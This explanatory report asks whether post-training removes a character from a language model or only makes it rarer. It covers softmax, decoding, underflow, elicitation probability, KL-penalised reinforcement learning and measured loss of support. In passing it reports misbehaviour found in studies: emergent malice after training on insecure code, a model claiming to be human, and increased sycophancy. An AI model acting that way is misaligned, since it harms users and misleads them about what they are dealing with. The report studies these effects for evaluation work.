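# Lowered probability or removal: telling whether post-training has eliminated a character from a language model

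## Characters, post-training and why a tiny probability matters

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it to predict text from books, web pages, code and conversations, then train it further to behave as an assistant. The text in the first phase comes from an enormous number of speakers, and a model that predicts it well can continue in many of their voices, such as those of a physicist, a forum troll or a minor character in a novel. The second phase makes most of these voices rare. Ordinary use can't show whether it makes any of them impossible, because someone who reads a few hundred answers would almost certainly miss a voice that appears once in a million.

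### From one token to a whole answer

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-support model with only four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

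Something then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one every time, so the toy model would always look up the order. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about two runs in a hundred would deny the request. Temperature, written T, is a setting that divides every score before the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. At T = 0.5 the chance of a denial drops to about 0.001, and at T = 2 it climbs to 0.079, although the model's scores are identical in all three cases. A tester who uses greedy decoding or a low temperature can therefore miss behaviour that customers will meet at temperature 1.

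Every token keeps some probability at any temperature because the exponential of any finite score is above zero, as Aboulalaâ points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Deployed systems often add truncation, which removes the least probable tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Truncation changes what the product can output but not the model's own probabilities.

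To write a whole answer, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Products of this kind shrink quickly. If the leading token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, the sequence of seven leading tokens has probability 0.45⁷, about 0.0037, or one draw in 270. (The example is Aboulalaâ's, who prints 0.0023, the result for a probability of 0.42 at each step.) Over a hundred steps, the probability of the sequence falls to about 2 in 10³⁵.

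Any particular long answer is therefore extremely improbable, including the ones a model's users see every day. The probability of a *kind* of answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers of that kind. Nobody can compute that sum by listing the answers, because there are too many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

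During sampling, one unlikely token can also redirect everything after it, because the model conditions each token on the ones before it. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a sampler is almost certain to draw at least one over 500 tokens. Most of these tokens produce a clumsy phrase, but if an answer happens to open with "Aye", the most likely continuation may be in a sailor's voice.

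### Base models and post-training

Researchers call the model at the end of the first phase a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate why it can produce characters. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, the opening of a story about Linda, who wants a reference from her ex-colleague David for a senior job. In the base model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job, feels torn, and finally writes a lukewarm letter. To predict text like that well, a model needs something that functions as a theory of what David wants and what he is hiding. The same is true of predicting the next post in a forum quarrel.

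Marks and colleagues call these simulated speakers "personas". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona. This report uses the plainer word "character" for a recognisable speaker who has a voice and aims and makes claims about himself.

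The running example is an invented character. Suppose we give a base model the fixed prompt "Who am I talking to?" and sample its answers at temperature 1. In 2% of them, or about 20 in every thousand, the speaker is a gruff ship's captain who insists that he is human. In the rest, the speakers are receptionists, novelists, chatbots, teenagers and so on.

One common way to picture this treats the base model as a mixture. The model's probability for an answer is then a weighted sum over possible speakers,

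P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

with P(c | x) the weight of character c given the prompt. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that these weights are far from uniform. The formula is a description of behaviour. No one has found a list of characters with weights beside them inside a model, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* rightly presents the whole idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate speakers as a hypothesis.

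The prompt greatly changes how probable each character is. Before post-training was routine, developers could get a passable assistant out of a base model by prompting alone. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful, which made more helpful replies the most probable continuation. Fiction can also make an AI character more probable. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, 74% of the base model's first-person claims to be an AI occurred where a story called for such a speaker.

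Post-training makes the assistant the default and no longer relies on the prompt to bring it out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an open recipe, Tülu 3, in three stages:

- Instruction tuning on about a million examples. The model trains to predict good answers written out in full.
- Preference training on about a million pairs of answers. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.
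- Reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. The model makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that pass.

These stages raise the probability of one helpful speaker who says it is an AI. Since probabilities sum to one, every other character, including the ship's captain, becomes less likely, even if the training data never mentions captains.

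### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published their account in February 2026 and credit the underlying ideas to earlier writers. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. On this view, a user of Claude is talking to a character in text the model is generating.

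The account explains some odd results. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks found that it also expressed a wish to harm people. If training in effect selects for the sort of speaker who would write the training text, then insecure code is evidence for a malicious speaker, and the model takes on that speaker's other malicious traits. Post-trained models also sometimes describe themselves as human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, mentions a Claude model that told staff it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, which nobody had trained it to say. A speaker who claims to be human can evidently survive post-training in some form, though the Assistant mistakenly describing itself as human is different from the captain character reappearing.

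Later studies give the account some support. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content from the internal activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training reuses what pretraining built. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that training on third-person stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. Both findings concern shared traits, emotions and ways of representing a speaker. They make it likely that a post-trained model still contains the material for a captain, but they don't establish how probable any captain is.

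Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster in an internet drawing, on which the model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other is the "operating system" view, on which the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. Between them is the "router" view, on which post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Their example is a model that has learned to imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case Bob is still in the model after post-training but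 appears only when the subject is raised.

The evidence on how much of the base model survives post-training is mixed. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as though the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would. This suggests that a good deal of the base model's range is intact outside the chat format. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the user's side of a conversation to continue, it wrote that a coin had come up heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time when heads meant a task it preferred and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Its base model stayed near even odds over many variants of the test, so post-training had also affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. Given the opening of a recipe for anthrax, again outside the chat format, Sonnet 4.5 always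 changed the subject, though "always" covers only the samples that were drawn.

Under the strictest form of the account, the captain would survive post-training with a lower probability. This form treats training as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. Each example raises the probability of the hypotheses about the speaker that predicted it and lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite. Conditioning multiplies a probability by some factor, and the result is zero only if the factor is zero. Marks and colleagues think this form is too strong for the evidence, partly because of the coin flips. They are also unsure how well the account will hold as developers lengthen post-training.

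### Rarer, or eliminated

After post-training, suppose that a tester samples a thousand answers to "Who am I talking to?" and the captain is in none of them. Two hypotheses fit:

Post-training made the captain rarer. Or post-training eliminated him.

"Eliminated" can mean several things, from an exact zero to a chance too small for any test to detect, but we can see why a tiny probability matters without choosing one. Suppose the captain now has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer. A test of a thousand answers will miss him 99.9% of the time. A service that handles a million queries a day will produce him once a day on average, and the chance that he appears at least once on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With a billion daily queries, he would appear about a thousand times a day.

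*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the mismatch between evaluation sets, which hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions daily. A captain who appears occasionally does no harm, but the same arithmetic applies to a character who explains how to make a dangerous chemical, one of the behaviours the paper studies.

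An average rate of one in a million can also include large differences between prompts. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour, and they find that the prompts with the highest values often account for much of the risk. Suppose the captain appears in 1% of answers about seafaring and in no others, and that one query in ten thousand is about seafaring. The overall rate is then one in a million. If a shipping company signs up and raises the share of seafaring queries to one in a hundred, the rate becomes one in ten thousand. A service with a million queries a day would then see the captain about a hundred times a day, although the model hasn't changed. If the captain were gone for every prompt, a change in the mix of queries could not raise the rate.

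Further training can also raise a small probability. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" was followed by "access" with probability 0.96 and by "feelings" with probability 0.0013. One stage of training then flattened this preference, making a completion about feelings roughly as likely as a mundane one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference stage more than doubled the rate at which OLMo-3-7B agreed sycophantically with users, and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. These cases involve a token and a trait rather than a character, and their starting rates were far above one in a million, but they show that later training stages don't always lower a probability.

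A character's absence would matter most in reinforcement learning, which works on the model's own attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, states that it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise describes preference training as reweighting behaviour the model can already produce. If the captain is gone, this kind of training cannot make him more likely. If he still has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer, it could, but a run that samples ten thousand answers has only about a 1% chance of producing him at all. He is more likely to return indirectly, when training rewards a trait he has, just as the insecure code brought out a malicious speaker nobody had asked for.

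Training on written examples does not have that limit. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose attempts became good enough to grade only after brief training on a few hundred worked examples. Training on a few hundred pages of a captain's speech could presumably add a captain character to a model that never had one.

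## What "removed" can mean, from exact zero to too rare to see

A developer who says that post-training removed the ship's captain could mean any of five things. The captain's probability might be exactly zero. It might be zero only under the settings that a product uses to pick tokens. He might be possible but rarer than some stated limit, either for one prompt or for every prompt in some set. Bringing him back might take as much training as teaching him to a model that never had him. An observation that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others, so a tester has to know which one the developer means.

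All five need a way to say which answers count. Let K be the set of finished answers that a judge accepts as the captain, where the judge is whatever rule, person or model makes that decision. The captain's probability at a prompt x is the sum over that set:

P(K | x) = Σ_{y ∈ K} P(y | x)

### Exact zero

The strictest claim is that P(K | x) = 0. Every captain answer then lies outside the model's support, the set of outputs with probability above zero.

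An ordinary language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. The softmax gives every token with a finite score a positive probability, and an answer's probability is a product of finitely many such numbers, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *The Invisible Leash?* about every finite answer that the generation rules permit, before they study how reinforcement learning changes which problems a model can solve.

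Post-training can't reduce a probability to exactly zero as long as the scores stay finite. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) states that one token can have a probability of exactly 1 only if every other score is minus infinity. But the proof also covers an untrained model with random weights. That model gives every one of the captain's speeches a positive probability, so a positive probability alone is no evidence that a model retains anything of the captain.

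Exact zeros come from a mask or from rounding. A mask is a rule in the surrounding program that sets chosen scores to minus infinity, for instance to force an answer into a fixed format. Because a mask bans tokens, a captain can still say "Yes, lad" when "Aye" is blocked. To remove him exactly, a mask would have to block every answer in K, including those that begin the way a receptionist's would.

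Rounding to zero, or underflow, happens when a number is too small for the computer's format. Programs usually subtract the top score from all the others before they take exponentials, so the top token gets exp(0) = 1 and a token that lies g below it gets exp(−g). The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A token therefore vanishes when

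exp(−g) < 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or g > 150 × ln 2 ≈ 104

Some hardware also replaces numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero, which lowers the required gap to about 87. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials can lower it a little further. In the toy customer-support model, the gap between the most and least probable tokens was only 3.5.

Low temperatures make underflow much more likely because dividing the scores by T widens the gaps between them when T is below 1. At T = 0.1, a gap of 10.4 in the original scores is enough to give a token a probability of exactly zero, though at T = 1 the same token has about 3/100,000 of the top token's probability. The limit also depends on the number format. After division by T, it is a gap of about 17 in 16-bit half precision and about 745 in 64-bit arithmetic. Because this kind of zero comes from the arithmetic, the same weights may not produce it on another machine.

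The product of an answer's token probabilities can underflow to zero, but a sampler can still produce the answer because it draws one token at a time. If each token has probability 0.45, the product rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic after about 130 tokens. Programs avoid this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying.

### Zero under the decoder

Picking tokens is the job of the decoder, a procedure separate from the model, as *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, takes care to point out. Write P_D for the distribution over answers that the model and a decoder D produce together. The claim is then

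P_D(K | x) = 0

and it can be true while P(K | x) is well above zero.

Top-p sampling, a common form of truncation, shows how. The decoder sorts the tokens by probability, keeps adding them to a list until their total reaches p, and drops the rest. Suppose that after "Who am I talking to?" a model has only four possible first tokens:

| Setting | "I" | "You" | "This" | "Aye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
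| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.26 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

At temperature 1, the first three tokens hold 0.96 of the probability. That is enough to meet a top-p cutoff of 0.95 but not 0.98, so "Aye" drops out at the lower cutoff. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution and reduces the first three tokens' share to 0.89, so "Aye" comes back. A tester using the settings in the third row could sample a billion answers without seeing one that began with "Aye", while a colleague sampling the same model with the settings in the fourth row would see one in every nine.

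Settings like these are common. In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which would also rule out "Aye" here.

A truncating decoder can produce an answer if each of its tokens survives truncation at its own step. The captain can therefore still appear when his usual opening is removed, since he might begin "I be the master of this vessel". But if all his answers begin with distinctive words ("Aye", "Ahoy", "Arr") that together hold less than 5% of the probability, top-p 0.95 may remove them all. The base model's captain had a 2% chance of appearing, so truncation could hide him even before post-training. Anyone comparing a base model sampled in full with an assistant sampled with truncation would then wrongly attribute his removal to post-training.

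*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains in general terms why some decoders produce zeros. It treats a decoder as choosing the next-token distribution q that has the highest average score minus λ times a penalty Ω(q). At the best q, every token still in play has the same value of

score − λ × (slope of the penalty)

and a token can sit at zero only if its own value there is no higher than that shared level. With no penalty, only the top-scoring tokens reach the level, and the result is greedy decoding. If the penalty is Σ q log q, which punishes concentration, its slope falls to minus infinity as a token's probability approaches zero. The token's value then rises without limit, so no token can stay at zero, and the best q is the softmax.

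### Tokens that greedy decoding can never pick

Greedy decoding produces one answer per prompt, and *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) represents it as a deterministic function from question to answer. The probability that the captain appears in response to a given prompt is therefore 0 or 1, and a single run shows which.

In a few models, greedy decoding gives a few tokens zero probability at every prompt because of how the model computes scores. The last layer of a language model takes a list x of d numbers, computed from the text so far, and has a list wᵢ of d weights for each token. The token's score is the dot product wᵢ · x, to which some models add a constant bᵢ. Since d may be only a few hundred or a few thousand, far fewer than the number of tokens, the scores can't vary independently. If there are no constants and one token's weights are a weighted average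 of other tokens' weights, then for any x its score is the same average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Geometrically, the token's weights are a point inside the convex hull of the other tokens' points, which is the shape those points span.

Suppose d = 2 and four tokens have the weights (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The fourth point is inside the triangle formed by the other three. The fourth token always scores 0, and for any x at least one of the others scores 0 or more, so greedy decoding will never prefer the fourth. But its softmax probability can be as high as 26%, so a sampler at temperature 1 could produce it about a quarter of the time.

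Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable and built an exact test for them. Token t can come first if some x satisfies

(wᵢ − w_t) · x + (bᵢ − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

and a standard method called linear programming can either find such an x or prove that none exists. Because the exact test is slow, they first ran a quick search that clears most tokens. They tested 150 public models. None of the 7 language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had an unargmaxable token. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one family of 32. The tokens were mostly single characters and encoding debris, and only two were recognisable stems of words, one of them the Russian for "preliminary".

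Later work makes it still less likely that this structure could prevent a character from appearing. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random last layer can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that, with as few as two dimensions, some choice of weights can match the top token's probability as closely as one likes, although it doesn't show that any particular trained model has such weights.

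A model's last layer can rule out most full rankings of the tokens by probability. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that a random last layer with seven tokens and three dimensions can produce only 352 of the 5,040 orders, and the share shrinks rapidly as the vocabulary grows. They took 100 complete rankings from a small model, Pythia 70M, then made a single training update that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. They also took one ranking from Olmo 3 8B and found that the last layer of its post-trained version could reproduce the first 2,480 tokens in order but not the first 2,481.

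So post-training does make some things strictly impossible, and so does any other small change to the weights. Producing the captain doesn't require the 2,481st token to keep its old rank, only a few plausible words near the top at each step. The structural tests also cover only the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues note that the rest of the model may never produce a ranking that the last layer allows, so passing the test does not show that any prompt will bring a token out.

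*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that outsiders can find unargmaxable tokens from a model's outputs, and describes them as tokens the model is unable to output. This description is true for greedy decoding but not for sampling in general.

### Below a resolution

An exact zero is nearly always the wrong thing to claim, and a decoder's zero lasts until someone changes a setting. A more useful claim puts a number on "rare". Let s(x) be the captain's elicitation probability at prompt x, which is P_D(K | x) under a stated decoder. The claim is

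s(x) ≤ ε

for some small positive ε.

Wu and colleagues set this up for problem solving, with an automatic checker of correct answers where the captain's case needs a judge of captains. For a model p and a set X of test questions they define the accessible set

A_ε(p) = {x ∈ X : s_p(x) > ε}

in which s_p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer passes the checker. Nobody can read s_p(x) off a model directly, so they also define what a tester can observe. A question belongs to the model's empirical support, Âₙ(p), if at least one of n sampled answers to it passes. With independent samples, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

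The number of samples determines the smallest probability that the test can tell from zero. If n answers contain no captain, the largest probability s still plausible at the 95% level solves (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so s is roughly 3/n. For 8,192 answers, Wu and colleagues get 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. The test can't distinguish a captain who appears once in ten thousand answers from one who never appears.

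The accessible set is fixed by the model and its decoder, but empirical support also depends on which answers happen to be sampled. Suppose the captain's rate is one in a thousand and a tester samples a thousand answers. The tester has a 63% chance of seeing him. Two testers sampling the same model will disagree about whether he appears 47% of the time. If post-training leaves his rate unchanged, there is still a 23% chance that he appears in the base model's thousand answers but not in the assistant's, which looks just like removal. Wu and colleagues find that more questions drop out of empirical support than enter it after reinforcement learning, but a single such change is weak evidence of removal.

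Judges also make the opposite error, mistaking ordinary answers for the captain's. A judge who does this with one ordinary answer in 10,000 has a 56% chance of doing it at least once over 8,192 answers, which would put an absent captain into empirical support. Wu and colleagues warn of the same problem with their checkers.

If a captain appears even once in a sample, the probability under that decoder is not exactly zero, provided that the judge is right about him. Whether one appearance also refutes s(x) ≤ ε depends on how many answers the tester sampled. If ε is one in a million, a captain in the first thousand answers is strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of seeing one would be at most 0.1% if the claim were true. A captain somewhere in a million answers is no evidence against it, because a rate of exactly one in a million would produce at least one 63% of the time.

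Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "support" in this looser, practical sense in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. They want training to preserve a non-negligible probability for each of the top few candidates at a step. They calculate the expected number of different next tokens in N samples as Σ_v (1 − (1 − p_v)ᴺ), where p_v is the probability of token v. With two tokens at 0.999 and 0.001, a hundred samples contain 1.1 different tokens on average. The rarer token is still in the support in the mathematical sense, but most testers who draw a hundred samples will not see it.

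### Out of reach for every prompt in a set

A low rate at "Who am I talking to?" leaves every other prompt open. Define the captain's reach over a set of prompts X as the highest elicitation probability that any of them attains:

reach(X) = max_{x ∈ X} s(x)

The claim is that reach(X) ≤ ε, or equivalently that the accessible set over X is empty. This is much stronger than a claim about the average. In the earlier seafaring example, the captain's average rate was one in a million, but his reach was at least one in a hundred.

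The reach depends on X, so a claim about "any prompt" means little unless it defines the set. Adding prompts to X can raise the reach but never lower it, so a result for ten thousand customer queries may not hold when one more is added. There are also far too many short prompts to test them all.

Whoever defines X also has to decide whether it includes requests for the character. If it includes "Answer as a gruff sea captain who insists he is human", a capable assistant may well comply, and the captain's reach will then be close to 1 however much post-training suppressed him elsewhere. A developer who worries only about the captain appearing unasked could reasonably exclude such requests. But if the character explains how to make a dangerous chemical, the developer would have to include them.

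### Hard to bring back by training

The remaining claim is about the weights. Anyone who can train the model can look for the captain in nearby versions of it as well as in the model itself. A simple budget ("no training run under an hour brings him back") is a natural way to state the claim, but it asks too much, since training might also add a captain to a model that never had one. The claim therefore needs a control:

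cost(θ, δ) ≥ cost(θ₀, δ)

Here cost(θ, δ) is the amount of training, under a fixed recipe, needed to raise the captain's elicitation probability from its value at weights θ to a target δ, and θ₀ are the weights of a comparable model that never had the captain. If the post-trained model reaches δ with much less training than the comparable model, some trace of the captain probably remained in it.

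This claim does not follow from the others. A mask that blocked every answer from the captain would make his probability exactly zero, but anyone with access to the program could undo this without any training by deleting the mask.

| Claim | In symbols | What it ranges over | Single observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zero | P(K \| x) = 0 | Every captain answer to one prompt, under the model's own probabilities | One captain answer in which every token has a finite score and no mask applies |
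| Zero under the decoder | P_D(K \| x) = 0 | Every captain answer to one prompt, under one decoder setting | One captain answer sampled at that setting |
| Below a resolution | s(x) ≤ ε | The captain's total probability at one prompt, for a stated decoder and judge | One captain in a run of far fewer than 1/ε answers |
| Out of reach | reach(X) ≤ ε | Every prompt in a stated set X | One prompt in X at which repeated sampling puts the captain's rate above ε |
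| Hard to bring back | cost(θ, δ) ≥ cost(θ₀, δ) | Versions of the model that a stated training recipe can produce | One training comparison in which the captain returns clearly sooner than the control model learns him |

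## How post-training lowers a character's probability

If reinforcement learning followed its mathematics exactly, it could make the ship's captain more than 20,000 times rarer but never impossible. Real training follows the mathematics only roughly, so it may leave a character more common than the formula predicts, or make him disappear from every test even though nobody tried to suppress him.

### The optimum with a penalty for change

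Reinforcement learning gives each answer y a number r(y), its reward, and adjusts the model so that the average reward rises. With no other constraint, the best policy is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. If π is the new distribution over answers to one prompt, training tries to maximise

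Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best π in a few lines. Add a term λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1), which forces the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

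r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The optimum therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales. That factor is positive for any finite reward, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Two answers with the same reward also keep the same ratio of probabilities.

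*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This is close to the strict conditioning that Marks and colleagues considered too strong a description of real post-training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option a positive probability if the reference model does, and concludes that this kind of training can't collapse onto a few options. The proof is sound, but the probabilities it guarantees can be too small for any test to detect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more helpful because it traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that goal, so the outcome depends on how carefully developers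 tune the penalty's strength, β.

### The captain at the optimum

Before training, the captain appears in 2% of answers to "Who am I talking to?". Suppose that each of his answers earns a reward of 0, that every other answer earns 1, and that β = 0.1. His new probability is

0.02 × e⁰ / (0.02 × e⁰ + 0.98 × e¹⁰) ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁷

or about 9 in 10 million. The result is very sensitive to β:

| β | Captain's probability at the optimum |
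|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 24 billion |
| 0.01 | about 8 in 10⁴⁶ |

None of these is zero, but no sampling test could distinguish the last from zero.

Some developers also replace the reference model with the current one from time to time, so training no longer keeps the model close to the original. If training reached the optimum both before and after one such replacement, the rewards would count twice. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would leave the captain as rare as one round at β = 0.05.

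The calculation assumes that all the captain's answers earn the same reward. If 1% of them were polite and useful enough to earn the full reward of 1, those answers would keep almost all their probability, and the captain's total probability would be about 1 in 5,000. Nearly all his remaining answers after training would be polite, so a judge looking for the base model's gruff captain could miss most of them.

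The objective has nearly the same value whether the captain is very rare or absent. In this example, its value is 0.98 before training and about 0.998 at the optimum, and setting the captain's probability to exactly zero would lower the optimum value by only 0.00000009. The formula rules out an exact zero, but such a small difference could hardly affect a noisy training run, and the captain's actual probability will depend on how the run proceeds.

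### Training sees only what the model samples

Training runs use a sample of answers rather than computing the sum over all of them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a small group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group makes no answer more or less likely.

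With eight answers per group, a captain who has a 2% chance of appearing in each answer appears in about 15% of groups, so training penalises him often. At one in 10,000, he appears in one group in 1,250, and at one in a million, in one group in 125,000. Training penalises him directly less often as he becomes rarer, so his probability could still be well above the optimum when training ends. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly cautions that the formula describes where training converges and only suggests what happens in practice, where stopping early also keeps a model near its reference.

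The protection from the KL penalty, which in theory keeps the captain's probability above zero, fades too. Developers usually estimate the penalty from the model's own answers, and Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that such an estimate can't directly restore a kind of answer the model has stopped producing.

Updates to other answers still affect the captain. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, work out what one sampled token does to all the scores at its step. If the token has a negative advantage, its score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The leading token therefore gains most. Peng and colleagues call this the squeeze effect. The first tokens from the earlier decoder example show it, with one exaggerated update that penalises "Aye":

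| First token | "I" | "You" | "This" | "Aye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The update penalised only "Aye", but it also made "You" and "This" less likely. Penalising the captain would therefore also lower the probability of a receptionist who usually opens with "You have reached the front desk".

Positive updates also concentrate probability on the leading token on average, because the model samples that token most often and so training reinforces it most often. Peng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens while training Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Under GRPO, the models sampled the leading token increasingly often. Training on negative examples alone slowed this concentration but did not stop it. In a small artificial problem with six equally good solutions, the model trained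 with GRPO ended up producing only one.

Chance alone can eliminate one of two equally good kinds of answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) describes a toy model with 300 possible answers, in which two groups of answers earned the full reward. In the simplest version, each group began with about 48% of the probability. The optimum would keep the two groups equally probable, but random differences in which answers the model sampled made their probabilities diverge, generally faster when it sampled fewer answers per update.

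In 832 of 900 later trials, some with groups of unequal size, one group became so rare within 1,000 updates that the model would sample it less than once per update on average. Only 2.6% of those groups rose back above that level in the next 200 updates. The toy model has no shared weights and no language, so its rates don't transfer to real models. But it shows that a character can almost stop appearing in samples even when its reward is no lower than the others'.

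The two earlier stages of post-training use fixed data, so they depend less on what the model samples. If none of a million instruction-tuning examples contains a captain, a model that fit them perfectly would give him probability zero. A model with finite scores cannot fit them perfectly, and developers stop training long before that point, but instruction tuning has no reward and, in its plain form, no penalty that keeps his probability at any particular level.

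### Solutions that disappeared from the samples

The nearest large measurement is of solutions to problems, where Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question, and 1,024 or 2,048 to each question in most other subjects. They then compared each pair's empirical support, the questions on which at least one answer passed:

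| Trained model | Both | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Models kept most of their solutions after further training, but in every pair of starting and trained models, more were lost than gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 still solved 93% of the questions its starting model had solved, but it lost 175 and gained only 48. The starting models already had some post-training (ProRL's was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), so these counts cover only a late stage of it.

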